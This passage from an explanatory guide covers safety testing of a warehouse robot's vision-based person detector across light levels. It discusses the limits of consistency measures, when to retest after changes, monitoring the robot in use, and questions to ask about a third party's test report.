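Rejecting the model is right if none of these measures meets the limits at an acceptable cost, or if nobody can collect enough evidence to tell whether one does. A rejected model may still suit a less demanding use. For example, the robot's detector could count people in the aisles to control the heating.

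### What consistency can't establish

In a safety case, an agreement rate is evidence that a change of light doesn't change the label, but not that the label is correct. Training for consistency has the same limit, because the consistency penalty that Liu and colleagues used doesn't penalize errors that appear in both pictures of a pair. At the strength they chose, the penalty raised the overlap on altered pictures by 0.5 points, which is about the chance variation between repeated training runs. When they made the penalty 400 times stronger, the overlap fell by more than 5 points, because the training began to reward matching outlines over correct ones.

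Stable, correct labels don't guarantee that the whole system is safe. *The missing link* (2021) gives an example in which a car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, so its detector must place the pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position. A detector could report "person" in every light and still fail this requirement by placing the person a metre too far to the left. The car's brakes, its speed and the delay between taking the picture and stopping also need to be tested.

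The results don't extend to conditions outside the test. Testing the robot under white lamps at three light levels doesn't show how it behaves under red emergency lighting, with dust on the lens or in the half-second after a power cut. The safety case should list such untested conditions so that the operator can test the robot in them or keep it out of them.

### When to test again

The table shows what to repeat when part of the system or its place of use changes.

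| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run it on the stored test photographs at every light level |
| New camera or lens | Photograph the test scenes again and run the whole test |
| New camera firmware | Photograph the scenes again, starting with the darkest level, where changes to noise reduction and exposure usually matter most |
| New site | Measure the light, count the encounters at each level, and add scenes if the lamps, floors or work clothes differ |
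| New alarm threshold | Test the alarm and the detector together |

As with light levels, the tester should compare the old and new versions scene by scene. An update might recognise 40 people in the dark whom the old version missed, but miss 15 whom the old version recognised. The total has improved by 25, yet the 15 new failures could all involve the dark blue overalls that the warehouse is about to introduce. Software engineers call such a failure a regression. NHTSA found the term often in Tesla's internal documents and has asked Tesla to explain how it defines and measures regressions and to provide comparisons between versions.

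### What to monitor in use

The robot can't record a person it never detected, so its log will understate the misses. The warehouse needs an independent source to find them, such as ceiling cameras, bumper contacts or staff reports. Someone should also check a random sample of recordings, with extra ones from the dark aisles, because only 1 percent of encounters happen in the dark.

The operator should track the share of encounters at each light level, how often the detector reports a person at each level, and the number of alarms, needless stops and near misses. A sudden fall in detections in dim light could mean fewer people or a dirty lens. With 1,000 dark encounters a year, or about 19 a week, weekly miss rates in the dark will vary widely by chance, so monthly totals are more useful. The safety case should state in advance which results will halt the robot's operation, for example any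 injury or more than 2 percent of encounters occurring in the dark.

### Questions to ask about someone else's test

Some of these questions resemble ones NHTSA asked Tesla, such as which conditions the system can't recognise and how far away it can detect and classify objects in each kind of visibility.

- What use and operating conditions did the tester have in mind, and do they match yours?
- How many lux fell on the object at each light level, and does the range include the darkest place where you will use the system?
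- Which model version, camera, firmware and exposure settings did the tester use?
- Did the tester photograph the dark scenes or compute them? If computed, do they include noise and blur?
- How often does the label change between two photographs taken in the same bright light?
- Does the report give both accuracy and agreement at each light level, with separate results for the objects that matter most?
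- How many separate scenes or people were there at the darkest level, and how wide is the interval?
- Did the tester fix the light levels, the measure and the pass mark before running the model?
- If there is an overall error rate, do its weights match the share of time your site spends in each kind of light?
- How far away can the system recognise a person at each light level, and is that far enough to stop?
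- Which poor conditions can the system not recognise, and what does it do in them?
- How often does the alarm fail, and does it fail in the same scenes as the model?
- Did the tester examine the whole system or only the model?
- What has changed since the test?
- Who carried out and paid for the test, and will they share the failed pictures and the full grid of labels?
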